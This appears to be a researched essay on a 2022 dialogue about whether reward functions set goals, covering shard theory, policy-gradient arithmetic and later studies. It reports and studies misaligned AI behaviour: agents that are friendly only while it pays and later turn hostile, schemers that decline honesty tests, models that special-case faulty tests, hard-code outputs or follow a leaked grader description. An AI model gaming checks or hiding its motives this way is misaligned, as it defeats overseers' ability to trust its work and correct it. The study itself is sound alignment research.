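# "A Short Dialogue on the Meaning of Reward Functions": Lang, Pope and Grietzer on what rewards teach

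## The dialogue and the view of reward it starts from

*A Short Dialogue on the Meaning of Reward Functions* is a conversation about reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system learns from numerical scores for what it does. Leon Lang, Quintin Pope and Peli Grietzer held it on Slack and posted it to the AI Alignment Forum on 19 November 2022. They disagree mildly about whether a reward function specifies a goal for the AI during training or only strengthens whatever thinking and behaviour came before the reward. The answer matters for AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that do what people want, because alignment researchers have put a lot of effort into designing reward functions that capture human values.

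The dialogue came out of the shard theory stream of SERI MATS, a training programme for people entering alignment research. Alex Turner encouraged the three to share it. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), lists him as a postdoc there. The dialogue takes about three minutes to read and drew little notice. GreaterWrong's *Shard Theory* page, a copy of the forum's listing, shows 45 points and no comments for it, compared with 355 points and 121 comments for the Turner essay it builds on.

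Lang did a PhD at the University of Amsterdam on the safety risks of training AI on human feedback, and now runs curriculum development at Iliad, which offers the Iliad Intensive course. Pope was a computer science doctoral student at Oregon State University, and the podcast AXRP (2023) introduced him as one of the leading researchers behind shard theory. Grietzer has a Harvard doctorate in comparative literature, done in collaboration with a mathematics institute in Jerusalem, and works on machine learning, philosophy and literary studies.

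### Reinforcement learning and the policy gradient

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, which is everything the agent acts on and that responds to it, including other players. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which in modern systems is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. A trajectory is one full run of situations and actions, such as a complete game. The reward function is a rule or program that outputs a number, the reward, for what the agent has just done. Training consists of running the policy, collecting the rewards and using them to adjust the network.

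Textbooks usually describe all this in terms of goals. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes that the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe the reward function as a measure of how good an action is in a given situation. The underlying arithmetic allows a different reading, which Turner's essay relies on.

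Policy gradient methods make actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. The simplest of them, REINFORCE, follows this expression, a condensed form of the one in Stanford's *Policy Gradients*:

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[R(\tau)\,\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, J(θ) for the total reward the policy earns on average, and τ for a trajectory. The term π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and R(τ) is the total reward for the run. The gradient of log π is the direction to adjust θ to make the same action more likely in the same situation. The method plays out many runs and, for every action in a run, pushes the network towards repeating that action in that situation, with a force proportional to the run's total reward. It then averages these pushes over the runs.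 As a result, according to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), actions leading to high returns gain probability and actions leading to low returns lose it.

A toy case makes this concrete. A robot comes across a piece of rubbish and either picks it up or walks on, each with probability 0.5. A single number θ, currently 0, sets the odds through the standard logistic function. Picking up earns a reward of 1 and walking on earns 0. If the robot picks the rubbish up, the nudge is 0.5 × 1. With a step size of 1, θ moves to 0.5 and the probability of picking up rises to about 0.62. If the robot walks on, the nudge is −0.5 × 0, and nothing changes at all. (With rewards that never go below zero, an action loses probability only because some other action gains it.)

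The reward enters this calculation only as a multiplier. No step gives the network a wish for the number 1, but the calculation doesn't rule one out, because the formula determines how strong the update is, not what inside a large network produced the picking up.

The probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they do not depend on θ. The environment still affects the expectation, because it helps determine which runs occur and therefore which actions are followed by reward.

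The textbooks are right in one obvious sense. The expression is the slope of J, so training does climb towards higher expected reward. The dispute is over what the trained network ends up pursuing.

### Turner's essay

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) makes two independent claims. The first is a prediction that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value their reward signal intrinsically and primarily. The second is that reward builds habits of computation into the network, rather than ranking outcomes by how good they are, as a utility function does. He wants designers to think of reward as setting a reinforcement schedule, meaning which behaviour actually gets rewarded, when and how much.

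For the prediction, Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. This definition is based on the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without any explicit internal representation of reward.

Turner's main example is a person eating pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and a process of credit assignment picks out the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. They included thoughts like "it'll be fun to see my friends", that the shop is nearby, and that it is time to get out a wallet. None of them was about reward, so thoughts about reward are not strengthened. Turner grants that if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza was going to be, *that* thought would be strengthened,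 and the person would drift towards caring about reward for its own sake. Whether a learner comes to want reward therefore depends on what was going on in it beforehand, which is an empirical matter for any particular network.

In the second example, a human presses a button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin. Turner replaces "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the connotation of pleasure. Each press strengthens the AI's routines for spotting rubbish and grabbing it. If the AI works out what the button does and considers pressing it, doing so would make it press the button more in future. Turner sees no reason why a system with rubbish-related habits would want that. If anything, a system that steers towards getting rubbish put away would foresee becoming a button-presser and leave the button alone.

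Turner responds to the objection that training selects for whatever earns the most reward, and so for agents that seek it. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce creatures that pursue genetic fitness. He also gives an example in which reward arrives exactly when the agent reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. This shows that we can't infer that training produced a reward-seeker just because it selected on reward. But by the same symmetry, the selection gives goal-seekers no advantage over reward-seekers. To argue that goal-seekers are more likely, Turner relies on a further guess, which he says he holds weakly, that habits concerning the task form first, and habits concerning reward come later and stay weaker. He also concedes that some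 people do seem to care about reward itself, and that this rules out confidently dismissing the possibility of reward-seeking agents.

Turner has narrowed the essay twice in ways that bear on the dialogue. On 15 November 2022, four days before Lang and colleagues posted their exchange, he withdrew the statement that reward in policy gradient methods reinforces the computations preceding it, because this is not true in general. He wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which do not plan with a learned model of the environment. These include REINFORCE and PPO, a widely used relative that limits how far a single update can move the policy. The essay therefore does not cover systems that search ahead for high-scoring actions.

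The view Turner attacks has serious defenders. In a retrospective under the essay, he recounts disputing the point with Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner. As Turner heard it, Bengio's talk had presented trained policies as reward maximisers by default. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, drew a more modest lesson from it that seems hard to deny: it is not true by definition that a trained system pursues reward, so anyone who believes it does has to argue for it.

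Turner and Pope built shard theory on this picture of reward. A shard is a learned piece of decision-making that activates in situations like those where it led to reward. In an example from CHAI, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. After many such events, a friendship shard forms. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, says the theory aims to explain how reinforcement schedules relate to the values that people and machines acquire. He also thought, based on base rates, that the attempt would probably fail.

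### The exchange

Lang opens by looking for the limits of Turner's slogan. Playing devil's advocate, he suggests that perhaps the reward does not matter. Designers could use a fairly dumb reward, provided the environment lets the agent reach it only by acting in line with human values. He gives the example of a board game that only a friendly player can win. He then objects that a smart agent might be nice only in order to win, and turn on people once it had the power. This is a version of deceptive alignment, in which an agent's good behaviour in training serves a different goal that it pursues later. Still as devil's advocate, he replies that training strengthens friendly behaviour just as much whether the friendliness is a means or an end. He then drops the role and says he is a bit sceptical, because people are generally social, yet powerful people often lose a good deal of their morality.

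Grietzer likes the idea and restates it as the claim that what matters is the reinforcement schedule, which is a function of the reward function and the environment together. Pope instead concludes that the reward matters but the *labels* people attach to it do not. He supports this with two reward functions that have different descriptions and identical effects, and he denies that any deep boundary separates the reward function from the environment. Grietzer objects that the boundary is still useful to anyone writing software and trying different combinations of the two. Pope agrees that it is convenient but warns against treating the labels as causes when reasoning. He adds that the actions the agent tries also matter a lot, which Grietzer's formula leaves out, and gives the example of a drug the agent never takes.

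Nobody responds to Lang's closing doubt about power, although it is the only point in the conversation that counts against the optimistic version of his argument. Pope and Grietzer spend their remaining turns discussing how to divide up a training setup.

The dialogue is about machine learning, but it keeps returning to powerful people and cocaine, examples that shard theorists treat as evidence. Pope has tentatively guessed that human learning within a lifetime supplies 60 per cent of the available evidence on how a learner's goals relate to the criterion that trained it. Lang, who reports the figure, agrees that more people should study how humans get their values, but does not go as far as Pope.

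### Lang's second look

Two months later, in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023), Lang split the position into separate claims and assessed each one. He agrees outright that training dynamics as a whole shape the agent: the network's starting point, the learning algorithm with its exploration and credit assignment, the order of the training tasks, the environment, and the reward function. This is Grietzer's point with more factors listed. But Lang cautions that many older arguments about the danger of maximising reward still apply when restated in the new terms. If training tends to increase reward over time, and tampering with the reward signal would yield an enormous amount of it, someone still has to explain why training would not lead to tampering.

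He is less sure than his devil's advocate was about whether agents end up caring about means or ends. He describes one agent, the friendly board-game player, as made of local habits, each strengthened because it led towards reward. For this agent, the old means may come to work as ends. He also describes an agent that builds a model of the world and searches for plans with good outcomes. He finds it harder to see how plain policy gradient training would produce this planner, though he grants that it might earn more reward. He marks the claim about such outcome-driven reasoning as undecided.

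He tentatively accepts the concept of a shard, but complains that for policy gradient agents the definition is so broad that he struggles to derive a falsifiable prediction from it. For instance, a useless action that happens shortly before a reward gains strength like any other action, yet the definition excludes it because a shard has to have been useful.

Lang is also undecided on the claim with the largest practical consequences, that a reward function need not be a good goal in itself. Shard theorists compare a reward function to a chisel, which does not have to look like the finished statue. If they are right, designers don't need to find a reward function that would be safe for a powerful system to maximise, a problem alignment researchers call outer alignment. Lang reports a counterargument from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, based on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure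 to stop tracking what it stood for once something optimises hard for it. Hubinger argues that even if no agent ever reaches the maximum of its reward function, a function whose maximum would be good is less prone to this failure as systems grow more capable.

The objection assumes only that stronger training gets closer to whatever the reward function scores highly. It does not depend on agents wanting reward, so Turner's prediction, even if correct, would not answer it. Lang keeps outer alignment as a possible approach but asks more of the people who pursue it. Lang wants them to explain how training on their reward function would produce the agent they want, and why their approach can compete with others that might be considerably easier because they do not need a reward function able to withstand hard optimisation.

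## The board game that only a friendly player can win

Playing devil's advocate, Lang imagines an AI that plays a partly cooperative board game with real people and is rewarded only for winning. The people help a player who treats them well and stop dealing with one who doesn't, so hostile strategies lose. The reward function has no term for friendliness, but the agent becomes friendly because that is how it wins.

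This is less paradoxical in Grietzer's restatement, where the reward function and the environment together determine the reinforcement schedule. The reward function looks unimportant in Lang's game only because the environment makes winning depend on friendliness.

### One step of training

Suppose the agent decides only how to open the game, and at first it opens friendly half the time and hostile half the time. Friendly openings win 80% of games and hostile ones 10%. The reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The network has one adjustable number for each opening, and a softmax function turns the two numbers into probabilities. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) use the same form for their learners in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*.

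In 40% of games the agent opens friendly and wins. The policy gradient then raises the friendly number by 0.5 and lowers the hostile one by 0.5. In 5% of games it opens hostile and wins, and the nudges go the other way. The remaining 55% are losses and change nothing. The average nudge to the friendly number is

$$0.40\times 0.5-0.05\times 0.5=0.175$$

and the hostile number moves by −0.175. At a learning rate of 1 the two numbers end up 0.35 apart, which makes the probability of a friendly opening 1/(1 + e^−0.35), or about 0.59. Nine such steps take it just past 0.90.

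If one fact about the people changes, so that hostile openings win 90% of games, the average nudge to the friendly number from the same even start is −0.025, and friendliness drops to about 0.49. The reward function is the same program in both cases, which illustrates Grietzer's point.

### Means and ends

Lang answered the worry about deceptive alignment by arguing that training strengthens friendliness equally whether it is a means or an end. Lang is right about the amount of reinforcement, which is the same either way when a friendly opening leads to a win. But if the opening came from a calculation that friendliness wins, then on Turner's own account of credit assignment, the reward strengthens that calculation too. Lang's reply therefore removes one reason to expect a schemer, but gives no reason to expect a player that values friendliness for its own sake.

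One agent is always friendly, and another is friendly only when that helps it win. While hostile play loses, both make the same moves and win 80% of their games, so any reward function gives them the same reward. Once hostile play starts winning 90% of games, the second agent turns hostile and the first stays friendly.

| Policy | Hostility wins 10% | Hostility wins 90%, training stopped | Hostility wins 90%, training continued |
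|---|---|---|---|
| Always be friendly | Friendly, wins 80% | Friendly, wins 80% | Drifts towards hostility if it ever tries it |
| Be friendly when it pays | Friendly, wins 80% | Hostile at once, wins 90% | Hostile at once, and training strengthens this |

The drift is slow because hostility's advantage is now only 10 percentage points, whereas friendliness's was 70. If the policy starts with a 0.90 probability of opening friendly, training needs about 67 average steps to bring that probability back down to 0.50. Starting from 0.99, it needs about 540, because hostile openings are so rare. At exactly 1, the policy would never try hostility and so would never learn that it works, but a softmax policy never reaches exactly 1.

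So if training stops, the outcome depends on which policy it happened to produce. Further training would eventually make even the sincerely friendly agent unfriendly.

The tie between the two policies is also easier to break than it looks. Hostile play wins 10% of games during training. If those wins are independent of whether friendly play would have won, hostile play would win and friendly play would lose in 2% of games. An agent that could spot those games in advance would win 82% of all games, and training would favour it outright.

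Lang's own doubt, that powerful people often lose much of their morality, is consistent with this account. Having power over people largely means that they can no longer refuse to deal with you, which corresponds to the jump from 10% to 90% in the game. The dialogue offers no evidence that power makes people less moral. Even if it does, that would be consistent with both rows of the table. Some people may have been decent only while it benefited them, and others may have gradually become worse as their bad behaviour kept working.

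### Learners who can refuse each other

Multi-agent experiments come fairly close to Lang's set-up. Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025), in *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, put 100 learning agents in a network and had neighbours play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 0. A defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with −1, so in any single game defection pays better. Each agent learns only from its own score. (The method, Sarsa, estimates the future score of each action, so it is a relative of the policy gradient rather than an instance of it.)

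Between games, either agent in a tie can cut it after seeing the other's last move, but both agents must agree to form a new one. Cutting or forming a tie earns no reward in itself.

The agents first learned to defect, within about 500 training episodes. Over the next several thousand, they learned to drop defectors and keep cooperators. Then Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move, spread through the population. By episode 20,000, more than 80% of agents were cooperating, and the population later reached full cooperation. Fan and colleagues averaged these results over 200 simulations. In comparison runs where agents could not change their ties, cooperation stayed below 20%.

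The speed of refusal mattered too. One revision of ties for every ten games was enough for full cooperation. At one for every hundred, agents could not get away from defectors fast enough, and cooperation ended at around 40%. (Oddly, it climbed back to about 95% at one per thousand, because the network had thinned out so much that defectors had few neighbours to exploit.)

Fan and colleagues' comparison runs lacked refusal from the start, whereas Lang worries about taking it away from agents that have already learned to cooperate. The experiment's final population is still suggestive. It was a stable mix of agents that always cooperate and agents that play Tit-for-Tat, whose cooperation is conditional. Tit-for-Tat is a mild sort of condition, since it retaliates rather than seeking out agents to exploit, but the two kinds of agent did emerge side by side, and they make the same moves and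 earn the same scores as long as everybody cooperates.

Agents don't even need to choose whom they meet next. In an earlier experiment from *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), an agent that left its partner got a random new one, and cooperation still came to prevail among 20 learners.

Russell and colleagues worked out why for policy gradient learners. In their version a partner's cooperation is worth b to an agent, and defecting saves the agent a cost c. Over two rounds, if partners always stay together or always separate, the combined advantage of cooperating is −2c, and they prove that the population ends in defection. If a pair stays together only when both cooperated, the advantage becomes

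$$b\,\mathrm{Var}-2c$$

where Var is the variance across the population in how likely agents are to cooperate. Take b = 3 and c = 0.1, with agents spread evenly from never cooperating to always cooperating, which gives a variance of 1/12. The advantage is then +0.05, compared with −0.2 without the rule. The payoffs are identical, and only the rule about who meets whom has changed. A rule that keeps two defectors together and splits up everyone else gives the same +0.05. Nothing in the environment has to recognise virtue, as long as cooperating improves the company an agent keeps.

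Other agents do have to see what someone has done. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues let 30 learning agents choose partners, who could not refuse. When agents knew only how others had treated them, the most common outcome was a defector exploiting a cooperator. Letting one random bystander watch each game raised mutual cooperation above 90%.

More information can also reduce cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, found that mutual cooperation fell below 30% when agents could identify their opponents but saw only one past move. With five or ten past moves, it rose above 50%. They attribute the drop to defectors learning to pick out the agents who always cooperate and avoid those who retaliate, much like the agent that wins 82% of its board games. Lang's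 game therefore requires a lot of its human players, who have to notice hostility and be free to act on it. It also requires that the agent be unable to tell which players won't act.

### Motives that fit the same play

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris generalise the problem of the two policies in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025). They treat an AI as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what it does. They ask how much the behaviour each pattern produces causes that pattern to have influence in the deployed AI, a test on which very different motives do well.

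In the board game, a reward-seeker plays friendly because winning brings reward. A schemer plays friendly because it wants something later and won't be deployed if it loses its games. Mallen and Shlegeris use the term "kludge" for a bundle of narrower drives, such as liking the people at the table and liking strong positions on the board. With the right weights, any of these could earn the maximum reward.

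Mallen and Shlegeris look at pressures other than reward to guess which motive training will produce. One pressure favours schemers, because a huge variety of long-term goals would all give an agent reason for the same good behaviour in training. Pressure for speed favours habits, because an agent that is friendly by habit can skip working out why friendliness helps.

One of Mallen and Shlegeris's considerations is close to Lang's reply. A schemer in training only has to earn reward, so its other tendencies might fade, and a network would be simpler without circuitry for situations that never come up. In the board game, the circuitry that might be lost is the clause "unless hostility pays". But they suggest that this may leave a reward-seeker, which would still turn hostile once hostility won 90% of games.

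Lang's example has no variety in training, which matters because an agent can win a single game by habit. Across a thousand unfamiliar games, it keeps meeting situations for which it has no habit, so training strengthens whatever process works out how to win each new game. Mallen and Shlegeris also allow that developers might use so few kinds of reward function that a set of habits is enough, in which case Lang's hope looks much more plausible.

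Developers could try to distinguish the motives by credibly offering a high reward for bad behaviour. In the game, they would tell the agent that hostility will win this time. A reward-seeker would take the offer, but a schemer that wants to reach deployment may well decline it, so declining would not show that the agent was friendly.

### Whether niceness survives reflection

The behavioral selection model barely covers an AI that reflects on its own motives and revises them. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects learned niceness to fail at that stage. In *Niceness is unnatural*, published in October 2022, a month before the dialogue, he argued against the hope that training among other agents would make an AI kind. He attributed something like that hope to the shard theorists, among others.

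Soares starts by arguing that kindness helped human ancestors form alliances and win trust, but that a reputation for honesty, or being easy for others to read, can do the same without anyone caring about anyone else. Human kindness also depends on many details, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger, and a mind with different details might not be recognisably kind. Power corrupts people, and some unfamiliar kind of power might corrupt an AI under conditions nobody thought to guard against. Empathy may depend on an accident of design, since people seem to model others with the machinery they use to model themselves.

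Soares's last argument bears most directly on Lang's reply. Suppose training does make the AI value friendliness for its own sake, but only when a smiling person is in front of the camera. The AI later notices that it treats people it can see differently from people it can't. It could resolve this inconsistency by extending its kindness or by dropping it, and Soares thinks small differences in how a mind settles such conflicts lead to very different results. The AI might also conclude that game theory serves the same purpose better and remove the kindness altogether.

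Soares made this point against shard theory itself that same month, in response to Turner's proposal for training an AI to value diamonds. He argued that an environment hard enough to require real thinking will also strengthen other drives, such as drives to understand the world or to use memory efficiently, so the intended value will be one of many when the AI starts to reflect. A board game that requires planning would have the same side effect.

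A reviewer of most of the shard theory posts replied that much of this concerns evolution, which nobody proposes to rerun. Human kindness now comes from the design of human brains, the reviewer argued, and researchers can study that design directly. If empathy needs a particular architecture, designers can treat that as a requirement. On the question of reflection, the reviewer argued that an agent that already values altruism, and endorses valuing it, will avoid resolving its conflicts in ways it can see would destroy that value. This seems right as far as it goes, but the agent must first come to endorse the value, and the reviewer conceded that getting through that period is probably not trivial. Turner had listed a version of the same problem as an open question in the diamond proposal, and neither side had experimental evidence.

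### The case for designing the reward

Soares doubts that the friendliness would last. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain's reward system might inform AI design, criticizes the other half of Lang's proposal, the crude reward. In *Reward Function Design* he argues that punishing an AI for lying looks the same to the AI as punishing it for getting caught. He calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what is visible from outside, as a reward for winning a board game does. The agent will sometimes break a rule unnoticed and benefit from it. Byrnes argues that over time it learns that undetected rule-breaking is good, and comes to act cooperative while looking for larger opportunities.

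His argument is mainly about a future AI that plans ahead using a learned model of the world, as he thinks the brain does. He extends it to language models if they come to get most of their ability from reinforcement learning. Turner limited his essay to methods that do not plan this way, so the two can both be right. But a player clever enough to hide its hostility from people is likely to plan ahead.

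Byrnes also has a different explanation of why people are decent. He thinks the human reward function responds to thoughts as well as events, so people get a small reward from merely imagining that a friend or someone they admire would approve, even when nobody is watching. He imagines a supernatural being secretly offering him a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens, and he is sure he would refuse.

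Byrnes offers the brain mechanism as a sketch, but if something like it is true, human sociability is poor evidence for Lang's recipe, because people have both a demanding social environment and a reward function with some built-in concern for others. Such a mechanism would also help explain why some powerful people stay decent once no one around them can refuse them, which the win rates in the board game cannot explain.

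## Two reward functions that never disagree during training

In the dialogue, Pope asks what physical fact Lang is describing in saying that the board game's reward was never about cooperation. The program that gives out the reward has no classifier that checks for cooperative play. But the physical system that runs the program does strengthen whatever thinking leads to cooperative play, and Pope thinks there is no further fact about what the reward is "about".

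He supports this by replacing the original reward function, which rewards winning, with one that rewards winning *and* being nice. Since he assumes that only nice players ever win, every game gets the same reward as before.

### The swap, outcome by outcome

Suppose again that the agent opens friendly in half its games and wins 80% of those. To fit Pope's assumption, suppose now that it never wins after a hostile opening.

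| Outcome | Share of games | "Win" pays | "Win and be nice" pays | Nudge to the friendly number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly win | 40% | 1 | 1 | +0.5 under both |
| Friendly loss | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 under both |
| Hostile loss | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 under both |
| Hostile win | 0% | 1 | 0 | −0.5 or 0, but it never happens |

The average nudge is 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20 under both functions, and one training step at a learning rate of 1 raises the probability of a friendly opening from 0.50 to about 0.60. The nudges also match in each individual game. If two training runs, one with each function, start from the same network and use the same random numbers, the first game brings the same reward in both, so the first update is the same, and so is every later game and update. The two runs therefore produce the same network, with the same motives, whatever those are. Adding "and be nice" to the reward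 function has no effect on whether the player is sincerely friendly or friendly only when that benefits it.

The two functions give different results once a hostile player can win. Starting from the same even split, the next table shows the average nudge to the friendly number as hostility becomes more successful.

| Reward function | Hostility never wins | Hostility wins 10% | Hostility wins 90% |
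|---|---|---|---|
| "Win" | +0.20 | +0.175 | −0.025 |
| "Win and be nice" | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At 90%, training on "win" makes the agent less friendly, while training on "win and be nice" makes it friendlier at the same rate as before. The gap between the two functions is always half the share of games that end in a hostile win. That share depends on both the policy and the people, and shrinks as the agent becomes friendlier.

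The length of training also matters. If one game in 10,000 ends in a hostile win, a run of 1,000 games has about a 90% chance of including none, in which case the choice of function makes no difference. A run of 100,000 games will include about ten.

### A name and a program

When Pope says that labels "do not matter at all", he runs together two claims that need different support.

A reward function's name has no effect in any environment, as long as the name doesn't reach the network. If a programmer renames the function from "win" to "friendship score" and leaves the code alone, the rewards stay the same in every game, including games nobody has played.

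The other is that two different functions have the same effect while they agree on everything that happens. "Win and be nice" is not a new name for "win". It is a different program, with an extra check that would return a different number after a hostile win. Whether the difference ever shows up depends on the people at the table, on what the agent tries and on how many games it plays. (The check also has to work. If it mistook one friendly win in twenty for a hostile one, the average nudge would drop to 0.19 even if hostility never won.)

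Pope calls talk of what a reward is about a "hanging reference", with no basis in what the implementation computes. This seems too strong, because what a program would output for a game that hasn't happened yet is a fact about the program, and designers who say that a reward function is about niceness usually mean something like this. Pope is right that this fact has no influence on training until such a game occurs. But the fact is still a good reason to care which function is in place when the environment might change, and it gives some support to the designers of robust reward functions, whose project Lang left undecided.

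Earlier in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues had published an experiment in which two reward functions agreed during training. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which always lay at the far end of the level. The agent would have earned the same reward on every successful run if it had been rewarded for reaching the end instead. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It could still play the game competently, but the rewards had not determined which of the two goals it would pursue. Putting the coin elsewhere in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

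### Where the reward function ends

Pope then claims more generally that no "Cartesian boundary" separates the reward function from the environment. The phrase alludes to Descartes's division of mind from matter. If the environment is set up so that only nice behaviour earns a reward, he asks why that part of the environment shouldn't count as part of the reward function. What makes some kinds of thinking more frequent may lie outside the component labelled "reward function".

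The board game supports his claim, at least for the opening move. In one set-up, people refuse to deal with hostile players, so hostility never wins, and the program rewards any win. In another, people tolerate hostility, which wins 90% of the time, but the program rewards only friendly wins. In both, a friendly opening earns a reward 80% of the time and a hostile one never does, so the average nudge is the same, +0.20.

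The table of nudges shows why Grietzer still found the division useful to engineers. Its six entries come from varying two reward functions and three kinds of people separately. Without the division, nobody could say that changing the people while keeping the code fixed turned +0.20 into −0.025. This is compatible with Pope's warning about mistaking labels for causes.

The standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto instead draws its main line between the agent and everything else. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, including a robot's motors and sensors, even though they are inside the robot. The calculation of reward is also outside the agent, even if it happens in the same body, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. The line marks only the limit of the agent's control, and an agent may know exactly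 how its rewards arise.

The textbook already groups the source of reward with the rest of the environment, so Pope's claim is less radical than it sounds. But in a closing parenthesis he also counts the system being trained as part of the environment, so the word no longer distinguishes the environment from anything else.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), mostly researchers at Google DeepMind, later gave a philosophical argument for treating even the agent's boundary as a matter of choice. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that whether a system counts as an agent depends on a "reference frame". The frame fixes the system's boundary, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. In one of their examples, a learner processes its observations with a neural network. An observer can count the whole network as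 the agent, or only the last few layers, in which case the earlier layers become part of the world that prepares the agent's input. They cite earlier work by Nan Jiang to point out that this choice can change important quantities, including which policy is optimal.

That supports Pope only partly, because Abel and colleagues discuss the boundary of the agent, not of the reward function, and offer no formal proof. If they are right, people choose where to draw the boundary, but the choice does more than classify things, because it changes the answers to technical questions.

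Their discussion of goals is closer to Pope's substitution. They recall a classical result about inferring a reward function from behaviour, which is that a function that is always zero is consistent with any behaviour because every policy does equally well on it. Someone who watched only the finished board-game player could not tell whether its goal was "win" or "win and be nice". Without some further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, the observer could not even rule out the function that is always zero.

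On Pope's view, "reward function" still has a modest meaning of its own, which comes from its role in training. In a plain policy gradient method, the reward function's output multiplies the update but is not an input to the network. The environment also supplies the situations that the network responds to. This difference matters in a game longer than one move. A hostile player whom people refuse to deal with becomes isolated, while one whom they tolerate ends up winning but gets no reward for it, so the two learn from different positions on the board even if their opening moves earn the same rewards. When training stops, the reward program no longer affects the agent, though the people remain in its environment.

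### Words the model can read

The policy gradient is computed from the situation s, the action a and the reward R, so a name that exists only in the designer's head has no effect on it. For a language model, however, the situation is text, including the instructions, the task description and anything else in the model's context. The update raises the probability of an answer *given that text*, so the same answer with the same reward produces a different update under a different prompt.

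A reward function's label can therefore affect the model when the model can read it. If a coding agent can open the file containing its own grader, the function's name and any comments the programmer left there are part of its environment. OpenAI gives an example from an evaluation in which a user asked a model for a random odd number. The context also contained what looked like a stray block of metadata, which described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model responded to that description by reasoning that it should produce an even number, and answered 4.

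In 2025 Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alex Turner tested whether a prompt could affect training even when every final answer in the training data was honest. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. Doing so is specification gaming, or scoring well by an unintended route, which many sources call reward hacking.

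The researchers first urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case them, and warned that it would otherwise go unrewarded. Under this prompt, 28% of its solutions gamed the tests. They kept only solutions that didn't game the tests, checking them with another language model and by hand, which left 146. Then they removed the urging from the prompt and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions.

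The fine-tuned model gamed the tests on new problems of the same kind more often than before, and nearly as often as a model given ordinary training on only gamed solutions. When the researchers instead left the urging in the prompt during training, gaming went down.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer probably explains this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of these passages, said it intended to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one case the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. It noticed that a test expected 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered a workaround, and then wrote the correct function. Training without the urging taught the model to reason this way unprompted.

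The same data raised gaming in GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini had gamed the tests often before training, and the data lowered their gaming, but less than ordinary training did. The difference from ordinary training appeared in every model, so hidden signals that pass only between copies of one model can't explain the whole effect.

Turner counted the result as evidence for the view that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. One problem is that the experiment used supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate chosen texts, and no reward function scored its attempts as it learned. Another is that reinforcement learning would normally have the model practise under the same prompt it is trained on, whereas this experiment depended on a mismatch between the two.

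The other problem came up in the discussion under the results, where a commenter distinguished the claim that a model's *written* reasoning affects what it learns from the claim that the underlying *cause* of its output does. The experiment tests the first claim. Turner's view of reward depends on something closer to the second, which doesn't follow from the first because training moves the network towards whatever change most easily makes the same text more likely, and that could be a different computation from the one that produced the text. Nobody had run the obvious comparison of training on the answers alone. The word "hacker" is also somewhat confusing here. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists this experiment as one that applies the term to hard-coding answers to faulty tests, which need not be the same as exploiting a reward function used in training.

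### Permission to cheat

Reinforcement learning experiments on *inoculation prompting* come closer to the dialogue's subject. Researchers using this technique tell a model during training that some bad behaviour is acceptable in that setting, to keep the behaviour from spreading to other situations. They aim to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.

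Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The model could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its prompt hinted at both. Some runs used the same problems and reward program but added a line to the prompt saying that passing the tests was the only goal and that gaming them counted as aligned behaviour in this case.

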